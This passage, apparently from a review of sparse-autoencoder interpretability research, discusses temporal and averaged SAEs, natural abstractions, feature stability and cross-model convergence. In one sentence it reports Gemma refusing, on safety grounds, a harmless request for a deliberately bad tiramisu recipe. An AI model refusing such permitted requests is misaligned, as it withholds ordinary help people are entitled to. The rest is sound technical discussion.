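The first term asks the high-level features to rebuild token $t$ alone, and the second asks the whole dictionary to do so. The third compares the high-level strengths $z_t$ with those of the previous token. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, with $s$ for cosine similarity, half of it is:

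$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp s\left(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\right)}$$

The other half matches the pairs in the opposite direction. The loss is low when a token's high-level features are more like its neighbour's than like those of tokens in other pairs. Without that comparison, the SAE could meet the steadiness requirement by keeping the same features active on every text.

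The researchers tested what these SAEs had learned by training probes on the features. They used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and labeled each token with its topic (such as European history), its context (the question it came from), and its part of speech. For both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, the Temporal SAEs clearly beat Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on topic and context, with little or no loss on part of speech. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia and another collection of web text.

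The context result is partly due to the loss, which directly rewards features that neighbouring tokens share. The topic result is more informative, but part-of-speech information was spread about equally between the high-level features and the rest, so meaning and grammar were only partly separated.

Changing the training also revealed a trade-off. These are the changes in the performance of five-feature probes on Pythia-160M, in percentage points:

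| Change to the Temporal SAE | Topic | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| make half the features high-level | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| penalise differences between neighbours, without contrasting other pairs | −7 | −10 | +1 |

Someone studying grammar would probably want different settings from someone looking for topics. Automatic interpretability scores wouldn't help them choose, since all three kinds of SAE averaged 0.83 on Gemma.

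### Averaging over longer spans

Turn-averaged SAEs go further and drop single tokens altogether. Der and colleagues take one turn in a conversation, average the activation vectors of its tokens, and train an otherwise ordinary SAE to rebuild the average:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} h_t \qquad\qquad \|\bar{h} - \mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(\bar{h}))\|^2$$

Averaging over a 200-token turn preserves the full strength of anything present at every token, but reduces anything present at only one token to 1/200 of its strength. Der and colleagues compare this to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

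In one example, a model wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The ordinary SAE's features were about digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE also had features for wrong answers to such puzzles and for stating incorrect facts confidently.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to ordinary text, using chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE has essentially the objective above. The average of a chunk can still preserve a repeated word or a style of formatting, so they also tried predicting a neighbouring chunk. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output, the Cross-Chunk objective is:

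$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|^2\right)$$

The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the first contains no information taken from the second. Two passages about a volcano may use different words, but their shared subject still helps to predict one from the other. A third version, Joint-Chunk, combines both tasks and can use half the dictionary to predict the neighbour.

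One test used a passage's SAE features to help find another passage from the same document among 749 candidates. The two passages shared very little vocabulary. The right passage was in the top five 77% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64% of the time with a Temporal SAE.

### Counting the high-level features

Wang and colleagues also took a census, drawing 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model read ten strongly activating texts from different documents, without knowing which SAE they came from. The feature counted as high-level if two conditions held:

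- One semantic or functional concept was the best explanation for at least six of the texts.
- No single surface rule was enough to explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, formatting and local syntax.

By this standard, 17.2% of BatchTopK features were high-level, compared with 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features. The samples are large enough that chance can't explain the difference.

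The standard is narrower than "conceptual" as this report uses the word. Names count as surface rules, so the Golden Gate Bridge feature might fail the standard even though it activates across languages and on pictures. The language model also didn't see activation values, which may have lowered the BatchTopK figure by making it harder to recognise a concept that a token-level feature detects at one point in a long passage.

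The Temporal SAE scored only 16.8% in the census, despite its good probing results. The census sampled from all the features, but the SAE's special loss applies to just a fifth of them, so the dictionary can have a useful set of topic features even if they are a small share of the total.

### Finding backtracking without "wait"

As described earlier, two token-level SAEs found under 5% of backtracking after Wang and colleagues removed its usual cue words. Mean-Chunk found 66%.

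The researchers used 400 passages written by a language model to choose one backtracking feature for each SAE. They set each feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of a sample of unrelated documents. The language model then rewrote 100 new passages, keeping the change of plan but replacing the wording. It also wrote versions that kept cue words but contained no backtracking.

The test was harder for the token-level SAEs. The rewrites removed words that had activated those SAEs' features, and the versions without backtracking deliberately included such words. Wang and colleagues didn't do an equivalent search for words that activate Mean-Chunk's features. They defend this choice because they want to find reasoning that lacks obvious cues. That is a sensible goal, but the comparison would be fairer if they removed the words that most activate each SAE's features.

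The results are less dramatic on a combined score for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. The score averages the share of reworded passages that a feature detects and the share of cue-only passages that it ignores, so a feature that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59% and 64%. The Temporal SAE detected the most reasoning on the original passages, which still had their cue words.

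### Whether this training imposes a level

An SAE trained to find steady features will find some, but this doesn't show that the language model uses them. The objection is strongest for averaging. Attention combines information from many tokens but weights them differently, while researchers calculate the plain average of a turn afterwards. An average can also reveal a topic even if the network doesn't represent its meaning. Medical text contains many medical words, so averaging even an untrained network's activations would probably give a recognisable direction for medicine. Training the same SAEs on a random network would be a good control.

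The usual reply is that token-level training makes assumptions too. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show this by reading the SAE objective as a statement about probability. Because the sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens, minimising it amounts to assuming that the features at different tokens are independent:

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

Under this assumption, knowing that one word belongs to a recipe doesn't help predict whether the next word does. But Lubana and colleagues found that in real activations, the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. Their alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. The language model's activations then help determine what counts as slow-moving, although the researchers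 still chose to make that split.

This is a good argument against treating token-level features as the neutral choice, but it doesn't show that the new features describe the model better, which requires looking at what they do. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reports that steering with high-level features more often changed the subject of the output while keeping it coherent than steering with other SAEs' features did. One medical feature still produced a plausible case report at a strength where a comparable Matryoshka feature produced repeated digits. This suggests that the high-level features affect content, though steering at every token suits features trained to stay active across tokens.

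Der and colleagues measured how much of the model's calculation each kind of feature accounted for. Features trained only on turn averages accounted for the least, and those from a nested SAE accounted for the most. The nested SAE's whole dictionary was trained to rebuild single tokens, and half of its features also had to rebuild the turn's average. The turn-level objective therefore seems to have helped when it was added to the token-level one, but not when it replaced it.

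### What disappears along with the words

The same study shows what is lost by averaging. In one test, a judge model had to match a list of feature labels to the right turn among ten. In another, it compared two lists and chose the more complete description of the turn's general characteristics. In the last two columns, predicting zero every time would give an error of 1.

| SAE | Identified the turn | Won on general description | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
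|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token-level | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The token-level labels were better for identifying a text because they named its unusual details. This couldn't help them in the description test, which used a summary of qualities such as topic and tone that deliberately avoided quoting the text. The test's result also depended on the judge. In a follow-up with four judge set-ups, three preferred the turn-averaged features, but the fourth was no better than chance.

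These methods also lose some meaning, because they select for patterns that last, and a concept can appear only briefly. If somebody mentions endless duration once in a long turn, averaging weakens the concept "for all eternity" as much as the word "forever". The feature for errors in code, which responded to a single misspelled variable, would be hard to find this way. Der and colleagues note that conceptual features in token-level SAEs often fire at scattered positions, which is also a problem for a method that rewards similarity between neighbours. Some lasting patterns also aren't meanings, and one of their turn-averaged features is for outlines with Roman numerals.

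Changing the training also changes how people should write and test labels. Der and colleagues' labelling model was given one activation value per turn for turn-averaged features, but individually marked tokens for token-level ones. Some of the difference in abstraction between the two kinds of feature may therefore come from the labelling. Tests that mark particular words also don't work for a feature with one value per passage, so its near misses have to be whole passages. Its label should specify the length of text it describes, as in "turns that state incorrect facts confidently".

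## Arguments over whether concepts have natural boundaries

Researchers' training choices affect whether an SAE's features follow words or topics. A labeller also needs to know whether anything besides those choices favours one level of abstraction. If the world or the language model contains natural groupings, a label that cuts across them is wrong, however convenient it is. If not, "plural nouns" and "plural nouns for people" are two summaries of the same activations, and one can be better only for a particular purpose. The disagreement over whether eleven San Francisco features are more real than one is a version of this question.

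Philosophers discuss whether concepts have natural boundaries in terms of natural kinds, meaning categories that follow real structure instead of human convention. In AI research, the alignment researcher John Wentworth has made the boldest defence of natural categories.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims:

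- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world.
- Human-compatibility: those summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind, including AI systems, learn roughly the same summaries.

The success of science is good evidence for abstractability. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all we need to predict how the gearbox will move. When balls bounce in a box, chaos soon makes their exact positions unpredictable, leaving only a few stable facts such as their number and total energy. However, the summary of an object depends on how far away we consider its effects. The gear's rotation matters to somebody a few feet away but not to somebody in another galaxy, so one object can have several good summaries.

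The way children learn words gives some support to human-compatibility. They need only a few examples, so they must favour some meanings over others before they hear the word. People who have never seen snow also learn the concept quickly once they see it. But people have similar brains and needs, so their agreement is weak evidence about other minds. People also find some levels of abstraction more natural than others, preferring "dog" to "animal" or "spaniel". Labelling models learn from human text and may well share that preference, which would bias their labels towards "dog" whatever the feature responds to.

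The claim that matters most to people who label features is that different minds converge on similar concepts. This is plausible because minds have limited memory and need to predict many of the same things, so they should keep similar summaries. But language models learn from text and pictures that people made, so even if measurements show that models share human concepts, the reason could be the shared data rather than the structure of the world.

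### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical condition under which one mind's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another's. In its main worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 flips, $X_1$ and $X_2$.

A latent is a variable that someone uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the coin's bias. A natural latent $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

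- Mediation: for anyone who knows the latent, one batch gives no further information about the other.

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

- Redundancy: either batch is enough to work out the latent, with at most a small uncertainty $\epsilon$, in bits.

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \qquad\qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

The exact bias satisfies mediation perfectly but not redundancy, because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of it. The median flip (heads or tails, whichever came up more often) nearly satisfies redundancy, since the two batches usually have the same median, and seeing one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's median. But it fails mediation, because if one batch has 900 heads, the other probably has about 900 too, and you can't tell that from the median alone.

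Recording the bias to a limited precision is a compromise. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and these are the approximate errors for different levels of precision:

| What Carol records about the bias | Uncertainty about it after one batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| which half of the range it is in | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| which tenth | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
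| which hundredth | 2.3 bits | under 0.05 bits |

Precise categories are hard to identify from one batch, while broad ones leave a lot unexplained. Tenths are a reasonable compromise, but nothing about the coin makes them better than twelfths.

Suppose a mint makes only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that lands heads 70%. "Which kind of coin" satisfies mediation exactly, and 100 flips are enough to leave less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty about it. This boundary is natural because no coins exist in between. Animal species are probably more like the mint's coins, while expressions of duration may be more like Carol's, since "for ages" and "for as long as anyone can remember" fall between a long time and forever.

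### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof starts from the requirement that Bob's latent carry all the information the two observations share. Alice can work out her latent from either observation, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent. Alice's guarantee covers those choices only if she can work out her latent from each observation alone.

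The result also holds approximately. If Bob's latent misses mediation by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and Alice's misses redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then:

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

If Alice uses the median and Bob uses the exact bias, this gives about 0.12 bits, so Bob can nearly always tell Alice's answer from his own.

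If "dog" is a natural latent and a language model meets the theorem's conditions, something inside the model must determine whether a dog is present. But it could be a combination of dozens of SAE features, so the theorem doesn't imply that any one of them should be labeled "dog". The theorem also requires the model and the person to make the same predictions and to divide the world into the same observations, and some sets of observations have no natural latent.

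The theorem doesn't settle which level is right either. For a given pair of observations, any two natural latents carry the same information, so only one level can qualify, but a different pair can have a natural latent at another level. If two specimens belong to the same unknown species, the species explains most of what they have in common, and an expert could identify it from either one, so "dog" is at the right level. If the two specimens are either both animals or both plants, but otherwise unrelated, the best summary of what they share is "animal" or "plant".

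Two copies of a page share its exact wording, while a page and its French translation share mainly its meaning. Natural latents could therefore support either a lexical or a conceptual label, depending on which texts someone compares.

### Objections to the hypothesis

Most of the published criticism predates the 2025 theorem. In the most detailed critique, *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) think the hypothesis is promising but the mathematics supports less of it than readers might assume.

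Their most serious objection for a labeller is that the result depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are on a line, either both to the left of zero or both to the right. Each particle's position reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. Physicists use positions to describe particles, but they also use the centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In that second description the redundancy disappears, because the distance doesn't reveal the side.

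Wentworth replied that the world has a strongly preferred division into variables because physical influences are local, so it makes little sense, for example, to use a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space. One critic answered that physicists routinely describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it. Wentworth's argument is weaker still for language. Nearby words influence each other, but researchers still have to decide whether to compare tokens, passages or whole turns in a conversation, and they have trained SAEs on all three.

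Chan and colleagues also object that the theory measures information without considering how a mind encodes it. Some functions scramble a message easily but are practically impossible to reverse, so the result still contains all the information but nobody can use it. Two minds could likewise have equivalent concepts with no practical way to translate between them. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap. The 2025 theorem leaves it open, since it shows that a translation exists but not that anyone can find it.

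Another gap in the theory was that it did not explain why a mind should track a gear's speed and temperature separately. Both are redundant, because one can estimate either from many parts of the gear, but so is any mixture of them, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature. Chan and colleagues also asked whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend into one another, which matters to a labeller choosing between "dog" and "animal".

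Wentworth largely accepted that the theorems didn't yet support several of the main claims, and that an earlier statement about how much they proved was too strong. Wentworth also agreed that results about infinite distances needed finite versions, and the error bounds in the 2025 theorem are progress toward those. In the two years after the project's announcement, the only experiments were small ones on networks that recognize handwritten digits.

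### Whether features are a model's basic concepts

Even if the world has natural groupings, a model's features might not match them. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a model computes entirely with directions in its activation space, each with a single meaning people can understand. If so, a complete list of labelled features would describe the whole model. SAE research requires only the weaker claim that models represent many things as directions, which good evidence supports.

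Critics of the strong version doubt that "a single meaning" is a clear idea. It is unclear, for example, whether "dog" is simpler than "greyhound" or is a combination of breeds. A model might also use variables that have no counterpart in its input or output. For instance, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which makes sense only to someone who knows what the program is doing. If a language model had a feature like that, the texts that activate it could look like noise.

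A feature's meaning can also depend on how the rest of the model uses it. For example, a feature may fire most strongly on plural nouns for people but affect verb agreement only by marking the subject as plural.

Saying that a model recognises Arabic using an Arabic feature also starts a regress, because we must still explain how the feature recognises Arabic. The feature might respond only to the letters or also to the grammar, and the label "Arabic" doesn't distinguish the two.

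The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can act on knowledge without representing it explicitly. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess system, might prefer a move because a long search through possible continuations favoured it, even if no single part of the system represents that reason. AlphaZero is an extreme case because its network works with a separate search program, but a language model's knowledge could also be spread over many small rules of thumb. An engineer who found no feature for deception would then have weak grounds for concluding that the model couldn't deceive.

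Defenders can point to many directions with clear effects, such as the feature for errors in code. There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions, because a network can easily read one to make a yes-or-no decision. But this supports the weak version more than the strong one. If models had a fixed list of basic features, dictionaries should eventually converge on it as they grow, and there is no good evidence that they do.

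Labellers don't need the strong hypothesis. The label "fires on errors in code" can be true whether or not the feature is one of the model's basic units. Calling the feature "the model's concept of an error" is a much stronger claim, and activations alone don't establish it.

### Concepts without human names

A model could also have clear concepts that people have no words for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they propose inventing new words for machine concepts. Their example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would call it something like "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

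Hewitt and colleagues say there is no one right level of abstraction, but that successful words tend to be at a useful level. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be used, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. Usefulness is a sensible test for feature labels too, although a feature can be narrow even if people would prefer a more reusable word.

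The researchers tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model, which wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them. They then added a new word, "good$_M$", to the request and adjusted only that word's input vector, so that Gemma favoured its highest-scoring responses over its lowest-scoring ones. Over 50 samples each, responses to requests for "extremely good$_M$" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 by Gemma's own scoring, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$". When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good$_M$", Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest, so using the new word showed the researchers something about Gemma's standards that they would have missed with the English word "good".

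The difference in scores is modest, and although the experiment shows that a new word can steer a model, it doesn't show that the word matches a concept the model already had. The researchers also knew what they wanted the word to mean, whereas a labeller usually starts with an unexplained feature and can't explain it just by inventing a name for it.

An odd activation pattern is weak evidence of an unfamiliar concept, because SAE training can also produce one. A feature that fires on words starting with S, except "short", would look alien to anyone who hadn't heard of feature absorption. The exception comes from the SAE's training, and the language model may well represent "starts with S" in the ordinary way. Before inventing a word for a strange pattern, it's worth checking whether another dictionary gives the same one. If it does, the new word needs a definition, examples and near misses,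 like any other label.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe a new concept with existing English words, in a sentence or a paragraph, but say this would be cumbersome, like having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". The disagreement over whether English needs new words is therefore partly about convenience. Some concepts may have no description that people could understand, which would be more worrying.

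### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call these alien concepts. If $C_M$ is the set of concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the set a person understands, then $C_M \setminus C_H$ contains everything the machine uses that the person doesn't yet understand. Some of those concepts only need a good explanation. The alien ones, $C_A$, are those that no explanation could make clear:

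$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

Explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts matter little. Its strong form says that, given enough time, good explanations and tools such as memory aids, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, while its weak form says they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpretability needs at least the weak form, because researchers can't explain a model whose main concepts they can't understand.

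They say they offer no arguments that the conjecture is true. They also leave open which systems it covers and how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour, so it isn't yet precise enough to test.

Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters in 2023. This shows that people can learn at least some of a network's unfamiliar concepts. But the researchers deliberately looked for concepts they could teach, and they taught them only to elite players, so the result doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

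Features that nobody can label are weak evidence against the optimistic view that people can understand a network's concepts. A feature with no visible pattern could be an alien concept, but it could also be noise, a variable like a loop counter, or a pattern that the chosen texts don't reveal. Until researchers can tell these cases apart, "no label found" is more accurate than "not understandable by people".

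### Letting the question choose the level

On the pragmatic view, the right level depends on what someone wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a general version of this, arguing that making crude changes to a model requires less detail than guaranteeing its safety. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people also have to choose how to measure precision. That choice can determine which label fits best, as it did for the "forever" feature.

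Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that no method is free of theory. Anyone who uses an SAE has already assumed that features are directions and that few of them are active at once. An SAE's results alone therefore can't show that the features it finds are the model's own units.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem. According to a review of Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted*, the brain is so complicated that scientists can do no better than organise their work around a range of simplifications. Language models are easier to study because researchers can record every activation and repeat every experiment exactly, but they still have to decide which details to leave out.

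The pragmatic view is convincing about how to choose between accurate labels. Someone explaining verb agreement can reasonably call a feature "plural nouns", while someone using the same feature to detect text about people needs the narrower label. The view is much less convincing if it claims that the right level depends only on purpose. Whether a feature fires on "for all eternity" doesn't depend on anyone's purpose, and "web development instructions" is an inaccurate label for a feature that responds only to Dart, whatever the label is used for.

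Natural latents fit this view better than one might expect. Someone has to choose which observations to compare, which is much like choosing a question, but whether a natural latent exists and what information it carries then depend on the world. For example, a person can choose to ask what two specimens of one species have in common, but whether the answer is their colour depends on the specimens.

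## Evidence on whether models share concepts with each other and with people

If some concepts are natural, separately trained systems should tend to learn them. This is the convergence claim in the natural abstraction hypothesis. Researchers have looked for this convergence by comparing SAEs trained on the same model, comparing different models, and comparing models with people. Comparing SAEs trained on the same model is the easiest to interpret because any difference must come from the SAEs.

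### Training the same dictionary twice

An SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

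For Pythia-160M, only 42% of the features in two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each met this standard, and for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% did. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

A feature with no match in the second dictionary can still have a good label. One such feature, labeled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865, but its assigned partner was almost unrelated and had a label about characters inside longer words. By contrast, a feature for adverbs of frequency, such as "often", appeared in both dictionaries with nearly the same direction. A good detection score is evidence that the label fits the feature, but another training run may not produce that feature.

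The amount of overlap depends on how the SAE is trained. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, and automatic interpretability scores didn't consistently improve with more data, so a labeller couldn't have told from either measure that most of the features were different.

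Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that each feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and a tenth in 5% or fewer. This doesn't contradict the 42%, because they used a different model, a smaller dictionary, and a looser standard that ignored the encoder weights.

These stable and unstable features tended to have different kinds of label. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of labels for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Labels for stable features also mentioned grammatical roles and broader meanings more often. Features labelled as word fragments are therefore the least likely to reappear in another run. Rarity may be part of the reason, since unstable features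 fired less than half as often as stable ones on average.

Retraining can also catch a problem that automatic scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, some labels still had high detection scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. However, a feature that reappears isn't necessarily a good unit. If the training objective favors a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short", every run could produce the same gap.

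### Different features in the same space

Other researchers have found strong similarities even between the dictionaries of different models. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features that fired on the same tokens. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation, pairs whose strongest tokens had nothing in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared how the decoder directions were arranged in each model, using two measures:

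- SVCCA looks for linear transformations that line up the main directions in one space with those in the other, then averages the correlations.
- RSA checks whether features that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

The feature spaces of a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B can be lined up well, with an SVCCA score of 0.70 compared with 0.009 for random pairs. The distances between individual features match only weakly, with an RSA score of 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero.

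Similarity also varied by subject. In two Pythia models, 24 features about emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. Features about countries scored 0.72 in the same models but 0.39 in two Gemma models, where the score wasn't significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

These results are compatible with the low overlap between seeds partly because Lan and colleagues measured only the one-fifth of features that already had a plausible partner. A high score for those features is little evidence about the rest.

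There is also a geometric reason. Suppose one dictionary has four features at right angles, $w_1$ to $w_4$, each of length 1. Another dictionary could have these four instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4) \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1+w_2-w_3-w_4)$$

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2+w_3-w_4) \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1-w_2-w_3+w_4)$$

The new features are also at right angles to each other and span the same four-dimensional space. But each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 or −0.5 with every old feature, so none would count as shared.

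Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features in GPT-2 rarely reappeared between runs, but as a group they occupied nearly the same region of the activation space each time. The researchers reproduced the effect with 100 invented features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but recovered those in the crowded plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all instability.

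A group label may therefore be more reproducible than the labels within it. If each run splits duration into different features, "duration" may describe something stable in the model, while the boundary between "forever" and "for ages" is specific to one dictionary. The stitching experiments led to a similar conclusion about dictionary size.

The evidence for similarity across models is also narrower than the term "universality" suggests. Lan and colleagues compared models that used the same tokenizer and mostly came from the same family, so a common design and similar training text could explain much of the similarity.

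### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Comparing vision models with language models is a harder test of whether models share concepts, because their inputs are so different. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall; here, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow.

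Their main measure doesn't use an SAE. It takes a collection of $n$ pictures with captions, gives the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and finds each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in both. If $P_i$ and $T_i$ are the two sets of neighbours for item $i$, then:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|P_i \cap T_i|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues measured alignment between language and vision models by comparing each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models, using 1,024 items from Wikipedia. Better language models generally aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16. On average, the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

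They also give a theoretical reason for convergence. Some training methods make the similarity of two items' vectors approach their pointwise mutual information, up to a constant:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This measures how much more often two events occur together than chance predicts. If every event had exactly one picture and one caption, both kinds of model would approach the same values. But real captions leave things out, and some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge these limits and report that more detailed captions gave higher alignment.

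The hypothesis doesn't by itself justify conceptual labels, even though a vision model doesn't read the captions. A language model's neighbours could match a vision model's even if the language model tracked only words. It could group two captions because both contain the word "church", while the vision model groups the corresponding pictures because both show a steeple.

This is close to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If something responds to dogs and also to foxes at dusk, its responses alone don't show whether it represents dogs and makes mistakes or represents "dog or fox at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance, including those used to support the Platonic hypothesis, can't resolve this. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the claim that they are converging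 on an underlying reality.

### How fine the agreement is

Some of the reported convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that certain similarity scores rise when models have longer activation vectors, even if the vectors are unrelated. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also raises scores for deeper models, because they have more pairs.

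To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole search each time. If $\tau$ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceeds, the corrected score is:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

Linear CKA, a common measure, compares the overall layout of two sets of vectors. After the correction, its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

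*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The paper connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network and counts the links that two models share. The number of shared links also increased with ability after correction. The trend weakened when the shared links had to have similar lengths, so models seem to converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

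However, an item's nearest neighbours in a small collection may not be very similar to it. Among 1,024 items, the nearest to a photograph of a car could be almost any other car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses much larger collections. In these, a vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while a language model's may be a caption about the same make.

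Alignment between vision and language models, measured with ten neighbours, fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. When the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection, alignment stayed about the same. Alignment between two vision models or two language models fell much less in the large collections, so the measure alone can't explain the fall. These results are fairly good evidence that vision and language models share broad groupings such as "cars", but much weaker evidence that they share narrower categories such as "cars seen from the side".

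A test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, supports that conclusion less clearly. Koepke and colleagues used RSA to compare vision models with language models, taking the agreement between vision models as a ceiling. When they ranked distances within one class, such as one kind of animal, vision and language models reached 77–85% of the ceiling. For distances between the average positions of classes, their agreement was 0.79, or about 84% of the figure for the least similar pair of vision models. On these numbers, vision and language models don't clearly agree less on the fine ordering within a class than on the coarse ordering between classes.

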